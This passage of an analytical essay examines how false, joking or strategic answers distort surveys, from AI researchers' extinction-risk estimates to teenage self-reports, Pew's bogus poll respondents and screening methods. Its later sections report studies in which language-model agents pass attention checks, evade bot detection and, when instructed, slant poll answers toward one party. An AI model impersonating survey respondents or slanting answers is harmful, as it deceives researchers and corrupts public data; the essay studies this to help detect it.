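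Given these shares, respondents who answered 25% or more contribute at least 2.5 points to the mean, those from 10% to 25% contribute at least 2.8, and those from 5% to 10% contribute about 1.0. That makes 6.3 points and leaves 2.7. Each 1% of respondents who answered 100% instead of 25% would add 0.75 points to the mean, so at most about 3.6% can have answered 100%. If the people who joked on the extinction question also gave 100% to the worst outcome here, at most about 3.6% joked, and the mean of the honest answers to the extinction question was at least about 13%.

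This wouldn't limit a strategic respondent who believed 5% and answered 30%. Strategic answers also violate the assumption that lying is unrelated to honest belief. If 5% of respondents lied and their real beliefs could be anything, the mean of all respondents' honest beliefs could be anywhere from 11.2% to 21.2%.

The median is less sensitive to exaggeration. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile of the extinction answers, with the three versions combined, was also 5%. It calculated this in case unconcerned people had dropped out or skipped the question, but the same figure can be used to check the effect of false answers. If the top 10% of answers were all false, the median of the remaining 90% would be the 45th percentile of the full data, which is still 5%.

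Suppose instead that some answers were falsely low, because people who were worried about extinction typed 0 to avoid a panic or because jokers chose 0 rather than 100. Deleting those answers would raise the median, and it would reach 10% once at least half of the remaining respondents had answered 10% or more. If a share s of all respondents answered 10% or more, this happens when false low answers make up at least 1 − 2s of all answers.

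The share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more was between 41.2% and 51.4%, depending on the version of the question. On the general version it can't have been above 50%, because the median was 5%. Removing falsely low answers would raise that median to 10% if they made up at most 17.6% of all answers, and possibly if there were very few. Exaggeration is the main threat to the mean, while answers that play down the risk could have lowered the median from 10% to 5%.

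### The 2024 survey and a doubled median

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The mean on the general extinction question was 18.3%, according to Portfolio, and the median was 10%. The median had doubled since 2023, while the mean had risen by only about 2 points.

The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds. Among the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, so the pooled median is just above the gap between two popular round answers, 5% and 10%. If 2% of the answers, about 30 people, were false and high, removing them would push the median below 10%, probably to near 5%. Because the 51% is rounded, the share needed to do this could be anything from 1% to 3%.

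A small change in honest opinion would have the same effect, and seems the more likely explanation for the rise. The share answering at least 10% was already between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the version. That year, the median could have stayed the same even with 10% false high answers, while 2% might have been enough to change the pooled median a year later.

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. If an analyst distrusted every answer above 25% and reduced it to 25%, a quarter of respondents would be at 25%, a quarter between 10% and 25%, a quarter between 1% and 10%, and a quarter between 0% and 1%. The mean would then be between 9% and about 15%, so the finding that researchers on average see a substantial risk doesn't depend on the people who gave very high answers.

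Comparisons between years are also fairly reliable if the share of false answers stays the same and the liars give similar answers each time. With 5% false answers in both rounds, the mean of the honest answers would have risen by 2.2 points, compared with 2.1 for all answers. The mean in each round could therefore be several points too high while the change between rounds was almost right. This would not hold if publicity about the survey led more people to answer strategically, which is possible because earlier rounds received a lot of attention.

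The pooled date for a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply also moved earlier, from 2047 to 2042, and the date for all occupations moved from 2116 to 2098. As in 2023, the two dates differ by much more than either changed between surveys.

### Wording and non-response

Random assignment can separate the effect of a question's wording from the effect of false answers. In 2023, answers to the version of the extinction question that specified "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" had a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10%. The general version covers every case that this version does, and others, so its probability should have been at least as high, but its mean was 3.2 points lower.

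Jokers are a poor explanation for this gap, because random assignment should have given both groups about the same share of them. For jokers to produce the gap, the share of answers of 100 would have to be almost 4 percentage points higher in the group asked about loss of control. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap is about 2.7 times its standard error and the 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. Describing a specific way for things to go wrong probably made the outcome seem more likely.

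How people enter probabilities could matter even more. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on whether they first saw examples of other low-probability events. In both cases people could have been answering honestly. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant something like 0.0001%, because a person who wanted a tiny whole number would have typed 0 or 1. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people would stick with 5% after thinking longer.

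Non-response is a separate problem from false answers, and screening the data can't address it, because people who don't take part give no answers to screen. In the worst case, it could also distort the mean much more. False answers from 5% of respondents could move the mean by only a few points. But if the 85% who didn't respond in 2023 all believed 0%, the mean for everyone with a working address would be 2.4%, and if they all believed 100%, it would be 87.4%. Nobody thinks either case is realistic.

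The team therefore looked for signs that the missing people were different. It used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. In the later journal version of the paper, Grace and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates. But there were some clear differences:

| Group | Likelihood of responding, compared with the average | Evidence on their views |
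|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% | Same 5% median for extinction as academics |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 57.8% of all respondents |
| People in Asia | 84% | 10% median for extinction among those who had studied there as undergraduates, against 5% for Europe and North America |

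These differences are too small to overturn the result. Correcting for the shortage of researchers in Asia would, if anything, raise the extinction estimate. The comparison can't detect people who avoided the survey because of their opinions but otherwise resembled those who took part. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people to explain why they had declined, and two of the twelve who gave a reason mentioned consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this was.

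The response rate fell to 10% in 2024, so this kind of bias could be larger in the newer results. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team uses to compile its list.

Selection can easily have a bigger effect than joke answers. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question. About 41% of the 2023 researchers' answers would have to be jokes of 100% to raise their mean that high.

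### The University College London survey

A larger survey by a team at University College London (UCL), *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), had a much less alarming headline result. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%.

The team collected the names of 165,226 authors from AI-related papers in an online repository and emailed a random selection of 99,516 in the summer of 2024. It offered no payment, which removed the motive to invent answers for money but probably also reduced participation. In all, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 completed it. The analysis used 4,260 of these responses.

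O'Donovan and colleagues explain that the difference of 1,058 completed surveys, or 20%, arose because they kept only those from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. This is a normal ethical requirement, not a screen for bad answers. It may have removed some careless respondents, but it would also have removed careful people who overlooked the box, and it would have kept anyone who consented and then answered as a joke.

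In 2025, AI Impacts objected that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%, that the team hadn't chosen the survey population transparently, that they didn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and that 20% of the completed surveys had apparently been excluded. In the 2026 paper, the team answers the point about exclusions and describes how they chose the population. The criticism about non-response is stronger than either of those.

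The response rates are harder to compare than they seem, because the two teams counted differently:

| What counts as a response | 2023 survey by AI Impacts | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
| Started, or answered at least one question | 15% | 7.6% |
| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% |
| Included in the UCL analysis | Does not apply | 4.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report the 7.6% response rate, whereas AI Impacts compared its own 15% with the 4%. AI Impacts also left failed email addresses out of its calculation. Its survey had the higher response rate on any reasonable count, but by a factor closer to two or three than to four.

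O’Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for asking for probabilities, which they argue treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and reveals little about how uncertain or divided they are. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. The large effects of question wording support their doubts about the forecasts. But their claim that the survey reveals little about disagreement among researchers seems too strong, since the middle half of the extinction answers in 2023 spanned 19 percentage points.

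The two headlines are compatible, because someone can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud or propaganda. The gap between them is therefore no evidence that people lied in either survey. The UCL result also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since it made "alignment and control" (whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control) a separate category, with 4%. Some researchers would count that as part of the concern about extinction.

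False answers would affect the UCL figure differently. The 3% corresponds to only about 110 of the 3,718 people who wrote something, so false answers from 3% of respondents could in theory account for all of them. But the researchers read the answers and sorted them by hand, so they had some chance of recognising a joke in a sentence about killer robots. A numerical answer of 100 would give no such clue. Deliberate understatement would be much harder to spot than a joke, because someone embarrassed to mention extinction could name misinformation instead.

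### No measured rate of false answers

No survey of AI experts seems to have measured what share of its answers were deliberately false. The AI Impacts and UCL teams removed answers for falling probabilities, mistaken invitations and missing consent. None of these indicates dishonesty, and a respondent who lied could have passed all three checks.

The bounds on the extinction estimate therefore depend on assumed shares of false answers. A share of 1% would hardly matter, and even 5% would leave the 2023 mean above 11%. Only a much larger share would eliminate the average researcher's concern. AI Impacts could partly measure this share by comparing what respondents said about themselves with public records, such as their citation counts or the year they started their PhD. The comparison would have to respect the promise of anonymity, and it would miss respondents who described themselves accurately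 but entered a false estimate, such as 100 as a joke.

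## Surveys that could check their respondents' answers

Researchers who survey teenagers have measured false answers to a few questions by checking the written answers against later interviews with the same teenagers or their parents.

### Claims that interviews contradicted

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Add Health, a long-running US study of young people that began in the 1990s. About 90,000 students filled in a questionnaire at school, and interviewers questioned 20,745 young people at home. The school questionnaire asked whether students had used an artificial hand, arm, leg or foot for the past twelve months or more. According to the study's codebook entry *Uses Artificial Arm, Leg, Hand, Foot*, 1,137 of 83,759 students (1.36%) said yes. In the home interviews, only 25 of 20,710 (0.12%) said yes, even though the question didn't require twelve months of use.

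If 0.12% of the students at school had an artificial limb, about 101 of the 1,137 claims were true and 91% were false. Checking individual students gave an even higher figure. MPR News' *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens* (2014) reports that 99% of 253 students who claimed an artificial limb were joking. It doesn't name the survey, but Add Health is a likely candidate, because a sample of that size would have included roughly 260 of the 1,137 claimants. Both figures illustrate the rare-trait problem, since only 1.2% to 1.3% of all students lied on this question, but they made up nearly all of the apparent limb users.

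False claims made up a smaller share of reported adoptions, but they affected a published result. *Comparisons of adopted and nonadopted adolescents in a large, nationally representative sample* (Miller, Christensen and colleagues, 2000) used the school questionnaire to compare 1,587 adopted teenagers with the rest of a sample of 87,165. The adopted group did worse in every area examined, including school, drug use, fighting and lying to parents. Relative to group size, adopted teenagers were about as common as the others in the middle of each scale, but at least three times as common near the extremes.

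Some of the same researchers then compared the questionnaires with the home interviews in *Questionnaire and Interview Inconsistencies Exaggerated Differences Between Adopted and Nonadopted Adolescents* (Fan, Miller and colleagues, 2002). They identified a group of students who had probably claimed to be adopted as a joke or out of dishonesty. These students also gave extreme answers about delinquency, so the earlier differences "may have been substantially overstated". MPR News, apparently describing the same work, reports that 19% of the self-described adoptees weren't adopted, according to their parents. Without them, the researchers no longer found a significant difference in drug use, drinking or skipping school. MPR News also reports that the original paper had to be retracted, though Fan and colleagues wrote only that the differences may have been overstated.

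If the 19% applied to all 1,587 claimed adoptees, about 300 students, or 0.35% of the sample, were pretending. That could be enough to produce the threefold difference at the extremes. Suppose 5% of non-adopted students and 15% of claimed adoptees report extreme drug use. If real adoptees also report it at a 5% rate, they account for about 4 of the 15 percentage points. The pretenders account for the other 11 if 58% of them report extreme drug use, which seems quite possible for people who are joking. But a modest real difference between the groups could also produce a large ratio at the extremes, so the researchers needed the interviews to distinguish between the two explanations.

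In *An Exploratory Study about Inaccuracy and Invalidity in Adolescent Self-Report Surveys*, Fan, Miller and colleagues (2006) separated students who were careless or confused from "jokesters", who gave false answers on purpose. The jokesters distorted some results considerably more than the careless or confused students did. Fan and colleagues concluded that jokesters may do little harm to studies of large groups but can seriously threaten research on adoptees, immigrants or disabled people.

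### Scoring respondents on unlikely answers

Most survey teams can't visit their respondents at home. Robinson-Cimpian developed a method for these cases after a reviewer asked how he and a co-author knew that the students in their 2011 study who said they were gay really were. It works roughly like this:

1. Choose questions with rare answers that a joker might find funny but that should have nothing to do with the trait under study, such as being blind, extremely tall or a parent of several children.
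2. Count how many of these rare answers each respondent gave.
3. Estimate the difference between the groups using all respondents.
4. Remove the respondents with the highest counts and estimate it again.

Robinson-Cimpian tried this with ten screening questions on 11,829 students from 22 Wisconsin high schools who had taken an online survey in 2012 (University of Illinois, *Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys*). More than 95% of students gave fewer than two rare answers, while about 2% gave three or more. Among students who said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning (LGBQ), 11.7% gave three or more, compared with 1.5% of those who said they were heterosexual.

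Removing the suspected mischievous responders changed the results substantially. Recent use of cocaine or crack was 12 percentage points more common among LGBQ students than among heterosexual students before the removal and 4 points more common after it, according to the American Educational Research Association's *Study: Addressing "Mischievous Responders" Would Increase Validity of Adolescent Research* (2014). The share of transgender students who reported frequently considering suicide fell from over 25% to under 1%. The gap in frequent suicidal thoughts between LGBQ and heterosexual students shrank by more than two thirds, and the gap between disabled and other students shrank by more than 80%.

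If Robinson-Cimpian removed the same 11.7% of LGBQ students from the cocaine analysis, those students must have reported cocaine use at a rate roughly 70 points higher than the remaining LGBQ students did, because removing them reduced the gap by 8 points. It is hard to believe that most teenagers who report several rare traits also use cocaine, so many of these answers were probably false.

However, nobody interviewed these students. The drop from 12 points to 4 is strong evidence that the gap depended on a few unusual respondents, but weaker evidence that the true gap is 4 points. According to AERA, Robinson-Cimpian acknowledged that the method can remove honest respondents and miss jokers who give too few rare answers.

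He also argued that removing as much as 5% of respondents would not be excessive, because some earlier studies suggested that up to 12% of young people answer untruthfully. MPR News mentions a survey that ended by asking respondents whether they had told the truth, and 12% admitted that they hadn't. This is a weak basis for a cut-off, because some respondents may have confessed falsely as a joke, others may have lied and denied it, and someone who had shaded a single answer could truthfully confess.

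### What the later studies found

Robinson-Cimpian, who later published as Joseph Cimpian, repeated the work with preregistered analysis plans, which are recorded beforehand so that researchers can't choose the method that gives the most striking result. *Planned Replication Analysis Using the 2015 YRBS National Study* describes one such plan, for a large US survey of high-school students called the Youth Risk Behavior Survey. The plan replaces the count of rare answers with a machine-learning model that tries to use seven screening questions to predict whether a student will report being LGBQ. The questions should in theory be unrelated to sexual orientation, so the plan attributes any successful prediction to jokers' patterns of extreme answers.

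*2017 YRBS Mischievous Responders* (Cimpian, 2019) summarises a preregistered replication by Cimpian and Jennifer Timmer that covered 20 outcomes in the 2017 Youth Risk Behavior Survey. Removing suspected jokers could halve the overall gap between LGBQ and heterosexual boys, but had a smaller effect among girls. Gaps in fighting at school, drunk driving and the use of cocaine, heroin and ecstasy mostly or completely disappeared.

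Cimpian and Timmer also compared four ways of handling respondents suspected of giving false answers. Scoring respondents with machine learning and removing the suspicious ones could shrink the gaps a lot, whereas keeping everyone and adjusting for suspicious answers in a regression had almost no effect. An analyst could therefore report a large correction or almost none from the same data, so fixing the analysis plan in advance is especially valuable.

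NYU Steinhardt's later *Mischievous Responders* reports that jokers may lead researchers to seriously overestimate drug and alcohol use among LGBQ youth, but probably have virtually no effect on estimates of their higher risk of bullying and suicidal thoughts. This seems to conflict with the Wisconsin data, where removing suspected jokers eliminated most of the gap in suicidal thoughts. The discrepancy may be because the Wisconsin figures counted only students who *frequently* considered suicide. Cimpian and Timmer were testing a theory that jokers distort results more when a question offers a more extreme answer, and "frequently" is more extreme than a plain yes.

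Fish and Russell (2018) applied two screening methods to Add Health and found much less distortion. Teenagers who reported same-sex attraction were no more likely than others to be jokesters. Six known differences remained after the correction, including those in depressive symptoms, alcohol use and cocaine use. Only the difference in suicidal thoughts among boys attracted to both sexes disappeared. These teenagers had probably answered more seriously because an interviewer came to their home, as the artificial-limb figures suggest. The contrast is a reason not to apply one survey's correction to another.

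### When an unusual life looks like a joke

An index of unlikely answers can also remove truthful people whose lives are unusual. In *A Response to Cimpian and Timmer (2020)*, Phillips, Felt and colleagues, two of whom had worked with Cimpian on the subject, objected that some screening questions were related to sexual orientation after all. Other studies had linked pregnancy, asthma and carrying a gun to school with being a sexual minority. A bisexual girl who truthfully reported all three would look like a joker, and removing respondents like her would make the gaps between groups appear smaller than they are.

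An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 500 students in a large survey are LGBQ and 8% of them have used cocaine, compared with 4% of other students. Another 50 students falsely claim to be LGBQ and to use cocaine. The real gap is 4 points, but the analyst's result depends on whom the screen removes:

| People removed | Apparent LGBQ students who report cocaine use | Gap |
|---|---|---|
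| Nobody | 90 of 550 (16.4%) | 12.4 points |
| The 50 jokers | 40 of 500 (8.0%) | 4.0 points |
| The jokers and 20 honest cocaine users | 20 of 480 (4.2%) | 0.2 points |

The gap shrinks at each step, and the analyst has no basis in the numbers for stopping at the second. Phillips and colleagues likewise wrote that a smaller gap is not in itself evidence that a screen works, and they criticised the cut-offs as arbitrary. In one of Cimpian's studies, the gaps changed significantly only after the analysts had removed 10% to 20% of the data, and removing that much probably discards many honest students.

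Fixed rules can also exclude respondents who answered truthfully. *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence*, a survey of teenagers, excluded respondents with a body mass index below 10 or above 40, and those who reported extremely poor hearing, sight and mobility together. A few teenagers do fit these descriptions, and they are likely to have more health problems than average.

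The best reply is to treat the method as a test of how fragile a result is, and to publish the estimates at several cut-offs. Cimpian, Timmer and Kim (2025) present it this way in *Guidance and Considerations When Performing Data‐Validity Checks*, where they call it a sensitivity analysis and discuss its limitations. If a gap shrinks sharply when the analyst removes 1% of respondents and then barely changes up to 5%, a few jokers are a good explanation. If it keeps shrinking with every cut, the screen may be removing honest people with the trait or behaviour under study. Readers can't see this difference if the analyst reports only one cut-off. Even several estimates can't establish why anyone gave an unusual answer, and Phillips and colleagues are right that researchers would have to interview respondents to find out.

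### Bogus respondents in online polls

Adults also give false answers, more likely for money than for amusement. Pew Research Center's *Bogus respondents bias poll results, not merely add noise* (2020) compared polls that recruited people in different ways. It counted respondents as bogus if they said they lived outside the United States, took the survey more than once, gave several written answers that didn't fit the question, or approved of everything they were asked about. These signs don't prove intent, since a careless person could show some of them.

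| How the poll found people | Share counted as bogus |
|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing website | 7% |
| Opt-in panels, which people can choose to join (average of three) | 5% |
| Panels recruited through home addresses (average of two) | 1% |

Bogus respondents tended to give positive answers, even when those answers made little political sense together. Among people who gave several irrelevant written answers, 74% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, compared with 41% of all respondents, and 80% approved of the 2010 health care law known as Obamacare, compared with 56% of all respondents. Of those in this group who approved of Trump, 86% also approved of Obamacare, compared with 12% of Trump's supporters in the address-recruited panels.

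When Pew's researchers removed the bogus respondents, Trump's approval fell from 35% to 31% in the crowdsourced poll and from 42% to 40% in one opt-in panel. Vladimir Putin's favourability fell by 3 points in two opt-in panels. But in two opt-in panels, the shares of people who trusted each party more on the economy didn't change. That question offered a choice between Democrats and Republicans, so someone who habitually says yes had no obvious answer. The address-recruited polls hardly changed on any question.

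The 4-point drop in the crowdsourced poll is close to the largest possible. If the other 93% of respondents gave Trump 31% approval and every bogus respondent approved, the result would be 35.8%. The actual result of 35% implies that almost nine in ten bogus respondents approved. These respondents shared a habit of saying yes, so their false answers mostly added up instead of canceling out.

Common quality checks would have missed much of this. People who answered too quickly, skipped questions or failed an attention check had ordinary opinions on average, with 51% to 58% approving of Obamacare. An analyst who looked only at them could conclude that bad respondents were harmless.

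### What carries over to AI researchers

A survey that emails published authors a private link resembles Pew's address-recruited panels more than its opt-in polls. About 1% of respondents in the address-recruited panels were bogus, a share too small to matter much for the 2023 extinction estimate. Researchers also answer alone, while students who joke in a classroom have an audience. A 14-year-old told MPR News that some classmates joked throughout a survey and afterwards talked about which answers they had made up.

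Still, 1% is only a guess for AI experts, and it leaves out most strategic answers. Few people in a general poll can expect to benefit from its result, but AI researchers may have jobs, funding or political aims that depend on how dangerous the public thinks AI is. A moderate exaggeration would not count as bogus under any of Pew's criteria. Pew's figures of 5% and 7% may be a better starting point for paid raters of AI answers, since developers often recruit these raters online for small tasks.

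The AI survey questions most like the failed cases measure how many researchers hold a rare belief, such as that extinction is almost certain. A few people answering as a joke could make up much of such a group. They could also inflate the mean estimate of the chance of full automation within ten years, for which the median answer was 0%. They would have much less effect on questions that divide researchers into two large groups.

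Results from small subgroups need the same caution. Suppose 1% of all respondents in the 2023 survey falsely joined the 10.3% who said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and also answered 100% for extinction. They would make up almost a tenth of the group and raise its mean from, say, 16% to about 24%, while the mean for the full sample would rise by less than one point. A strategic respondent might give both answers to make the exaggerated estimate seem better informed, though a joker would have no particular reason to. Comparisons between academia and industry are less vulnerable, as long as both groups are large and the analyst uses medians.

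Robinson-Cimpian's index would be hard to apply to existing AI surveys. It relies on rare answers that are unrelated to the outcome, but most questions in these surveys are about AI, and a sincere researcher who expects rapid progress may well give extreme answers to many of them. An index built from those answers would flag people like Yampolskiy. Most respondents also receive only a random subset of the questions, so the analyst would have few answers to compare across all respondents.

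Checking respondents' claims about themselves against public records is more practical, and a survey team could protect anonymity by comparing only totals. Suppose 60 respondents said they had chaired the main committee of one of the six conferences or journals, but records showed that only 20 of the invited researchers had. At least 40 of the claims would be false, though some could be careless mistakes. Add Health's totals revealed false claims of artificial limbs in the same way, without matching individual students.

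## Tests of screening methods, including against AI-written answers

Survey teams that can't check their respondents' claims rely on screening, which means finding suspicious respondents or answers and removing them before the analysis.

### What each screen can detect

| Screen | Warning sign | What it can catch | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check | A wrong answer to a question such as "please select 'strongly agree'" | Careless people and simple bots | Anyone who reads the question, including jokers |
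| Impossible claim | Having eaten at a restaurant that doesn't exist | People who say yes to everything, and some jokers | Plausible lies |
| Contradiction | Agreeing with both "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk" | Careless people and habitual yes-sayers | A liar with a consistent story |
| Timing and typing | Very fast answers or pasted text | People who rush, some bots and some AI-written text | Someone who lies at normal speed |
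| Duplicate accounts | Several accounts on one device | Someone who collects the payment repeatedly | Someone who lies once |
| Identity | No matching identity document or invitation | Outsiders who misstate who they are | Invited people who lie |

A strategic answer from an invited expert, such as a moderately exaggerated estimate of the risk of extinction, would pass all of these checks. Screening mainly protects a survey against careless and fraudulent respondents.

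Passing one screen is also weak evidence that someone would pass another. Kay (2025) gave 27 pairs of contradictory statements to people from three recruitment platforms. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, people who agreed with one statement also tended to agree with its opposite in over 96% of the pairs. Neither removing those who failed common attention checks nor recruiting only workers with good reputations solved the problem.

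Response times can also mislead by making human answers look like a bot's. In early 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots had entered one of their own datasets, based on unusual patterns in response times. Chetverikov argued in a reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, that unusual response times do not imply bots. Van der Stigchel's team then accepted that their markers could not establish that bots were present, but still considered such studies vulnerable, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*.

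Identity checks matter most when a survey is open to anyone with the link. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a Delphi study launched in September 2025. Its organisers shared the link on social media and expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the team suspected that AI had generated most of them. If they were right, the share of false answers exceeded the median's breakdown point of one half. Private links like those AI Impacts emails to published authors would have kept most of these responses out.

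An identity check at enrolment doesn't show who answers later. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, investigated MTurk accounts with a history of poor answers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, 96% of the problematic respondents used Indian English names for pictured objects, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Litman's team interviewed some of them by video and confirmed they were people. The team also found people buying and selling MTurk worker accounts on Facebook.

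### How many removed respondents were honest

A screen makes two kinds of error, because it lets some false respondents through and removes some honest ones. Let s be the share of false respondents it removes and f the share of honest respondents it removes by mistake. If a share ε of all respondents are false, the honest share of those removed is

(1 − ε)f / ((1 − ε)f + εs)

Andrew Gordon (2026), a researcher at the recruitment company Prolific, tested several screening methods in *Authenticity checks*. Gordon gave the same survey to 125 people and to five AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate a web browser. Each agent took the survey 25 times. A set of four attention checks caught 32% of the agents' attempts and wrongly flagged 14% of the people. Tracking mouse movements caught 94% of the attempts and wrongly flagged 4% of the people.

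For a survey of 1,000 people, these rates give the following results:

| False respondents | Screen | False removed | Honest removed | Honest share of those removed | False share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | Attention checks | 3 | 139 | 98% | 0.8% |
| 10 (1%) | Mouse tracking | 9 | 40 | 81% | 0.1% |
| 50 (5%) | Attention checks | 16 | 133 | 89% | 4.0% |
| 50 (5%) | Mouse tracking | 47 | 38 | 45% | 0.3% |
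| 200 (20%) | Attention checks | 64 | 112 | 64% | 16.5% |
| 200 (20%) | Mouse tracking | 188 | 32 | 15% | 1.5% |

With 1% false respondents, even the good screen removes about four honest people for each false one. An analyst who reports that the screen found 49 false respondents would overstate their number fivefold. The attention checks are worse, since they discard 14% of the honest sample to reduce the false share from 5% to 4%.

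Some of the people who failed the attention checks may have been careless, and the analyst might want to exclude them. But honest, generally careful people also have lapses. Justin Sulik, a psychologist who has studied the quality of online data, told the Association for Psychological Science that a moment's inattention doesn't make someone's data poor overall. Excluding such people at random only makes the estimate less precise, but if people with less time or weaker English fail more often, excluding them also biases it.

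Gordon recommends combining several methods, but this works well only if each method rarely flags honest people. A check for contradictory answers caught 30% of the agents' attempts and wrongly flagged 15% of people. If its errors were independent of the attention checks' errors, removing everyone who failed either would catch 52% of the agents but discard 27% of honest respondents. Removing only those who failed both would discard 2% of honest respondents but catch fewer than 10% of the agents.

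### An AI respondent that passes attention checks

Attention checks can find bots that are unable to read the questions, but language models read them easily. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers whole surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini. For each survey, the program received an invented profile, including age, education level, income and home state, and it kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent.

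Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, took 20 attention checks from published research and gave each one to the program 300 times, with a new profile every time. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never gave an impossible or extremely unlikely answer, such as having visited the moon or been elected president. Gordon's agents passed 68% of attention checks, compared with 86% for people. Pass rates evidently vary a lot between programs, but a researcher can't assume that a respondent who passes is human.

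Westwood also had the program answer strategically by instructing it to favour a political party. Without the instruction, 38% of its invented respondents preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. The figure rose to 97% when he told it to favour Republicans and fell to 1% when he told it to favour Democrats. The party affiliations it reported hardly changed.

Westwood estimated the possible damage using seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. Depending on the poll, 10 to 52 slanted answers would have reversed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

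These numbers are small because the race was close. If a candidate leads by 30 respondents, 31 extra answers for the opponent reverse the lead, whether they come from programs or people. In a poll of 1,599, the range of 10 to 52 corresponds to leads of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The false answers have this effect because they all favour the same candidate. Pew found that 5% of respondents in opt-in panels were bogus, which would be 80 people in a poll of this size, but they didn't consistently favour one party.

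Westwood didn't insert any answers into a real poll, and acknowledged that an attacker would also have to create accounts and be selected for the survey. He thought that polls anyone can join were the most exposed, and that polls that recruit through home addresses or random phone numbers were probably immune.

### Whether AI agents have entered real surveys

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a questionnaire is much easier than staying undetected in a managed panel. Westwood had shown that a program can complete a survey when someone gives it the link. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch track each member's identity, devices and behaviour across surveys, so a program would have to build a believable history there and take part repeatedly without standing out, which Westwood had not tested.

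This is a good objection to any claim that such programs are already common, but it doesn't show that they couldn't get in. Of the reply's five authors, Gordon works at Prolific and David Rothschild used to advise the company. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply in May 2026.

Westwood and Samuel Frederick had by then published evidence from a real platform. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an initial audit of one platform that used typing speed and pasting to detect AI. According to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Westwood and Frederick projected that AI assistance at a rate of 4.4% would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. For 4.4% of answers to raise an average by 2.3 points,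 they must average about 52 points higher than the other answers. A gap that large is plausible for a question on which chatbots nearly always agree and people don't, but it would be unusual on other questions.

Rothschild and colleagues complained that Westwood and Frederick hadn't provided their questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis, or indicated that they had used established methods to discourage AI assistance. Rothschild and colleagues therefore thought the reported rate was probably higher than in a typical study. Pasted text is at least as consistent with a person consulting a chatbot as with an autonomous program, so the audit doesn't establish whether AI agents can remain in a managed panel.

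Gordon then led a field study that looked for agents directly, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). The team recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from 10 platforms and used Prolific's own tool to detect automated browsing. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the suppliers and around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The study's abstract gives a range of 11% to 16% for MTurk.

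Even the flagged responses on MTurk probably came from scripted bots rather than AI. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots that the team ran through the same survey outperformed humans on nearly all measures. The study found that differences between platforms in the quality of human answers had an effect several times larger than that of AI agents or AI-assisted answers.

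In validation tests, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With so few human surveys, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 2.4%, at 95% confidence. In the field, the tool flagged fewer than 1% of 4,800 responses, so it can't have wrongly flagged much above 1% of people. It is harder to know how many AI agents it missed, because the 125 AI surveys came from only five programs, one of them built by Prolific, and a fraudster's program might behave differently.

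Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, and a third used to advise the company. The other authors told Retraction Watch that Prolific hadn't paid them for their contributions. The company has a commercial interest in the tool. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, has promoted a guarantee to compensate researchers if an AI agent is detected in their study. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, pointed to this interest and said nobody could verify the results, because Prolific hadn't given outside researchers access to the tool. The objection is fair, though Rothschild and colleagues make a similar complaint about Westwood, who withheld the code for his program.

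Zhang and colleagues, all based at universities, published a more open study in October 2026. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people, who took the survey in person so that the researchers could be sure they were human. On some tests, more than 16% of the people failed, which would have made those tests useless for estimating how common AI agents are. Five tests worked well. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of these, while every commercial AI agent with basic instructions failed at least one.

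The team then used these five tests on seven online platforms:

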